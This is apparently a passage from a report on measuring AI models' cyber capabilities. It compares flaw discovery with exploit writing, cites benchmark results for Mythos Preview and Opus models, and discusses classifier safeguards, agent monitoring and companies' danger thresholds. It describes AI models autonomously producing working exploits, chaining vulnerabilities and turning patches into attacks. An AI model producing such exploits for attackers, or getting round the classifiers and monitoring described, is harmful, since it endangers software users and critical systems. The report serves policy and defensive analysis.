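Results also go out of date quickly. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. A month later it announced Mythos Preview, which could exploit many of them. Even a test of Mythos Preview might have missed the change. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some evaluators tested an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one.

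The most basic problem is that an attacker doesn't need the model to do the tool's job unaided. TinyLlama guessed no password exactly in the test by Rehman and colleagues, but a more capable model could run a conventional password guesser. A miss by the model alone is almost no evidence of what the model and tool could do together. An attacker can also train an open model further for the task. If the developer removed relevant material, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the attacker can include it in that training.

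A miss is stronger evidence of safety if a current model fails despite having suitable tools, a good harness and many attempts. The evidence is also stronger if the model fails by a wide margin, since a slightly better model may be only weeks away.

### One hundred reports with fourteen real flaws

Precision can matter a great deal to one user and hardly at all to another. In Semgrep's test on 11 web applications, 14% of Claude Code's reports were correct. At that rate, 100 reports contain 14 real flaws and 86 false alarms. Suppose an attacker can check each report automatically for $1, while a defender takes 30 minutes to review each one by hand. The figures in the table are illustrative.

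| | Attacker with an automatic check | Defender reviewing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 reports | $100 | 50 hours |
| Spent on false alarms | $86 | 43 hours |
| Per real flaw | about $7 | about 3.6 hours |

The attacker would have little trouble working with this precision, while the defender would lose more than a working week to false alarms. Mozilla describes the burden on software projects as an "asymmetric cost", because anyone can easily prompt a model to report a problem, but maintainers need time to work out whether it is real. A model that proves too noisy for developers in a benchmark may therefore still be useful to an attacker.

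Missed flaws matter more to a defender than to an attacker, because a defender wants to find every serious flaw and an attacker may need only one. If a model finds half of the flaws in a program, a defender who fixes that half is still exposed to the rest, while an attacker may already have enough for an attack.

Checking a lead isn't always easier for attackers than for defenders, though. An attacker can use AddressSanitizer to confirm a memory error in a program running on their own computer. But to check a suspected permission flaw in someone else's website, they may have to send requests to the live site, where each of the 86 false leads could set off an alarm. The site's owner can run the same checks on a private copy.

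### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A scanner only reports flaws. To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is usually harder to produce than evidence that the flaw exists. Cheng and colleagues distinguish an exploit from a proof of concept, which shows only that someone can reproduce or reach the flaw. For example, an input that crashes a browser is a proof of concept, while an exploit might let the attacker run their own code in that browser.

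Two models could therefore both match a scanner exactly and still pose very different risks. Suppose each finds 14 real flaws. If the first model has a 0.5% chance of turning any given flaw into a working exploit, its chance of producing at least one exploit is about 7%. If the second has a 10% chance per flaw, its chance of producing at least one is about 77%.

Anthropic's Firefox results show a gap of this kind. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. When Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit them, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. They repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and came close another 29 times.

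Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of the later experiment's 250 trials, or 72%. But almost every successful run chose the same two flaws as the best candidates, so the results are evidence that the model is reliable, not that it found 181 different ways into Firefox. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws, and the test left out the browser's process sandbox, which keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would need further flaws to get past the sandbox in the real browser. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did this in a separate case, combining four vulnerabilities in one exploit.

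Two other benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, show the same jump. Both give the model a flaw and ask it to write the exploit, so neither score depends on finding the flaw. ExploitGym has 898 known flaws in widely used software, and success on it in the table means the model used the given flaw to run code without permission.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, without the process sandbox | 181 exploits in 250 trials | 2 in several hundred attempts |
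| ExploitBench, full control of the program | 21 of 41 flaws | 0 of 41 |
| ExploitGym, using the given flaw | 157 of 898 | 15 of 898 |

Every model tested on ExploitBench could reach or trigger the flaws, so a test that measured only that would have shown no difference between them. Anthropic staff ran the Claude models on both benchmarks, and the makers of ExploitBench checked the results and transcripts from their own benchmark. ExploitGym allowed only two hours per flaw but switched off the standard defences, so its results could understate what a patient attacker would achieve or overstate what would work against a well-protected target.

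Mythos Preview's 157 successes on ExploitGym, 17% of the full set, also look better when impossible tasks are excluded. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's makers estimate only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this kind of exploit. If 65% do, the model solved about 27% of the possible tasks.

Mythos Preview can't exploit every flaw it finds. Carlini and colleagues describe a memory error in software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate, for which the model could not produce a working exploit. The number of flaws it finds is therefore a poor guide to the number of possible attacks.

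### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026 and treated the two skills separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on exploitation, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

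The intervals overlap, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain, but the newer exploitation tests show a large gap. Many of the tests people first used to compare the two models were so easy that both scored close to the maximum. Their similar scores didn't show that they were equally capable.

The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret. In April, the number of published high and critical vulnerabilities across 21 organisations that included users of Mythos Preview was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. It is unclear how much of this increase was due to the new model, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and an older model with that budget might have found many of the same flaws.

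A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many vulnerabilities. If the organisations spent four times as much on searching, they would have found fewer vulnerabilities per dollar than before. Epoch AI doesn't have the spending figures to check this. It also found no suitable public benchmark for discovery, because the existing ones were too easy for the best models.

The first Mythos scan of curl found only one confirmed vulnerability. Other AI tools had already searched the code, so Epoch AI takes this result as a sign that earlier models were also good at discovery. It thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area are fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Skill at exploitation probably helps reduce false alarms, because a model that can write a working exploit has good evidence that the flaw is real. Discovery and exploitation can therefore help each other in practice, even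 though they are separate skills in a test.

### How these results affected releases

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of its ability to exploit vulnerabilities. Cheng and colleagues write that they were most worried by its ability to turn vulnerabilities into the parts of an exploit and combine those parts into complete attacks. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy research institute IAPS, calls this arrangement "differential access", meaning that trusted defenders get a capability before others do. In October, Anthropic replaced the arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

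Anthropic released Fable 5 to general users in June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went to a small group of defenders with some safeguards lifted. Separate AI classifiers monitor conversations with Fable 5, and if they detect a risky request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the classifiers cover offensive work in general, including scouting a target, discovering flaws and writing exploits.

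Passing a blocked request to Opus 4.8 makes sense only if that model's help adds little risk. Opus 4.8 could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so Anthropic evidently accepts that general users will have some ability to find flaws. The company is trying to withhold the abilities Fable 5 has beyond that.

The safeguards also block some defenders. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless, and the version it trained after the Amazon report interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. SecurityWeek reports that at least 95% of early sessions ran without a switch to the weaker model, but that is weak evidence about how often security professionals run into the safeguards. If only 2% of sessions involved security work, the classifiers could have interrupted every one and left 98% of sessions untouched.

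### Do companies' danger thresholds refer to existing tools?

Large AI companies publish frameworks listing the capabilities that should trigger stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sets out several companies' cyber thresholds as of February. Most of these thresholds depend on whether a model could help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or could carry out a whole attack by itself.

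The table shortens the wording of thresholds from five companies. The entries for OpenAI come from OpenAI's own announcements, and the rest come from the Frontier Model Forum.

| Company | What the model could do | What the threshold compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Other publicly available research or tools |
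| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional severe harm | "Additional" implies a comparison, but the wording doesn't specify one |
| Meta, second threshold | Automatically discover and reliably exploit critical flaws in popular, well-secured software | How soon defenders can find and patch the flaws |
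| OpenAI, High | Develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or help with complex, stealthy intrusions | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Do the same for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Not stated |

Of these, only Amazon's threshold explicitly uses existing tools as the standard. A model that merely matches a tool doesn't meet it, because the model has to provide material help beyond the tool. A comparison with a scanner would still be useful evidence for Amazon, since it shows what the model adds. For the other companies, it would be indirect evidence at best, because their thresholds mostly concern exploits and complete attacks.

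The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies haven't agreed on what counts as "significant" help, and that the frameworks generally focus on low-skilled attackers, with little coverage of highly skilled, well-funded groups, which could do the most harm. A model that saves an expert team months of work might not cross a threshold written for novices.

Some of the frameworks have changed since February. The main table of thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy covers biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in a separate compliance framework with its own capability levels.

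OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches the High capability level, and during development for one that reaches Critical. In August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's activity as an agent. It based the decision on tests of coding and hacking ability and on expert assessments, and the announcement mentions no comparison with a security tool.

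Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. An earlier blog post about the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had called the High cyber threshold vague and objected that a model might greatly strengthen human attackers long before it could automate their work. OpenAI's later description of the threshold includes models that "meaningfully assist" with certain intrusions, which answers part of the objection. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also counts significantly lower barriers to entry as a cyber risk.

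### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. A developer can scan new code before anyone else sees it, and one fix can protect every user of a program. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, similarly said that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" when discussing the flaws Mythos Preview found in the browser, according to the news story *Mozilla: Anthropic's Mythos found 271 zero-day vulnerabilities in Firefox 150*.

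Mozilla has engineers who can fix hundreds of flaws in a month, but most projects don't. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by November still had no known patch. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the project fixes it, and an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw in the meantime.

A patch can also help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong with the old version. Carlini and colleagues report that turning a published fix into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Mythos Preview did it without human help, in one case in under a day and for less than $2,000. A company that installs updates ten days after their release is safe from an exploit that takes two weeks to write, but is exposed for nine days to one that takes a day.

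Faster updates would reduce this exposure, and Carlini and colleagues urge companies to install security fixes automatically where they can. That is realistic for a web browser but much harder for a hospital scanner or a factory controller, because the owner may be unable to update it without stopping work, or its maker may no longer exist.

Attackers also have the advantage of needing only one way in, but a single flaw is often not enough. They may still have to escape a sandbox, obtain wider permissions and avoid detection, and the defender can stop them at any of these steps. The defender's advantage shrinks if models become good at the whole sequence, as the tests on simulated networks suggest they are, although nobody was defending those networks.

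The risk of misuse also depends on who gets the strongest models first. Restricted access gives defenders a head start, but that head start may be short. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Many projects may need longer than that to fix the flaws already reported to them.
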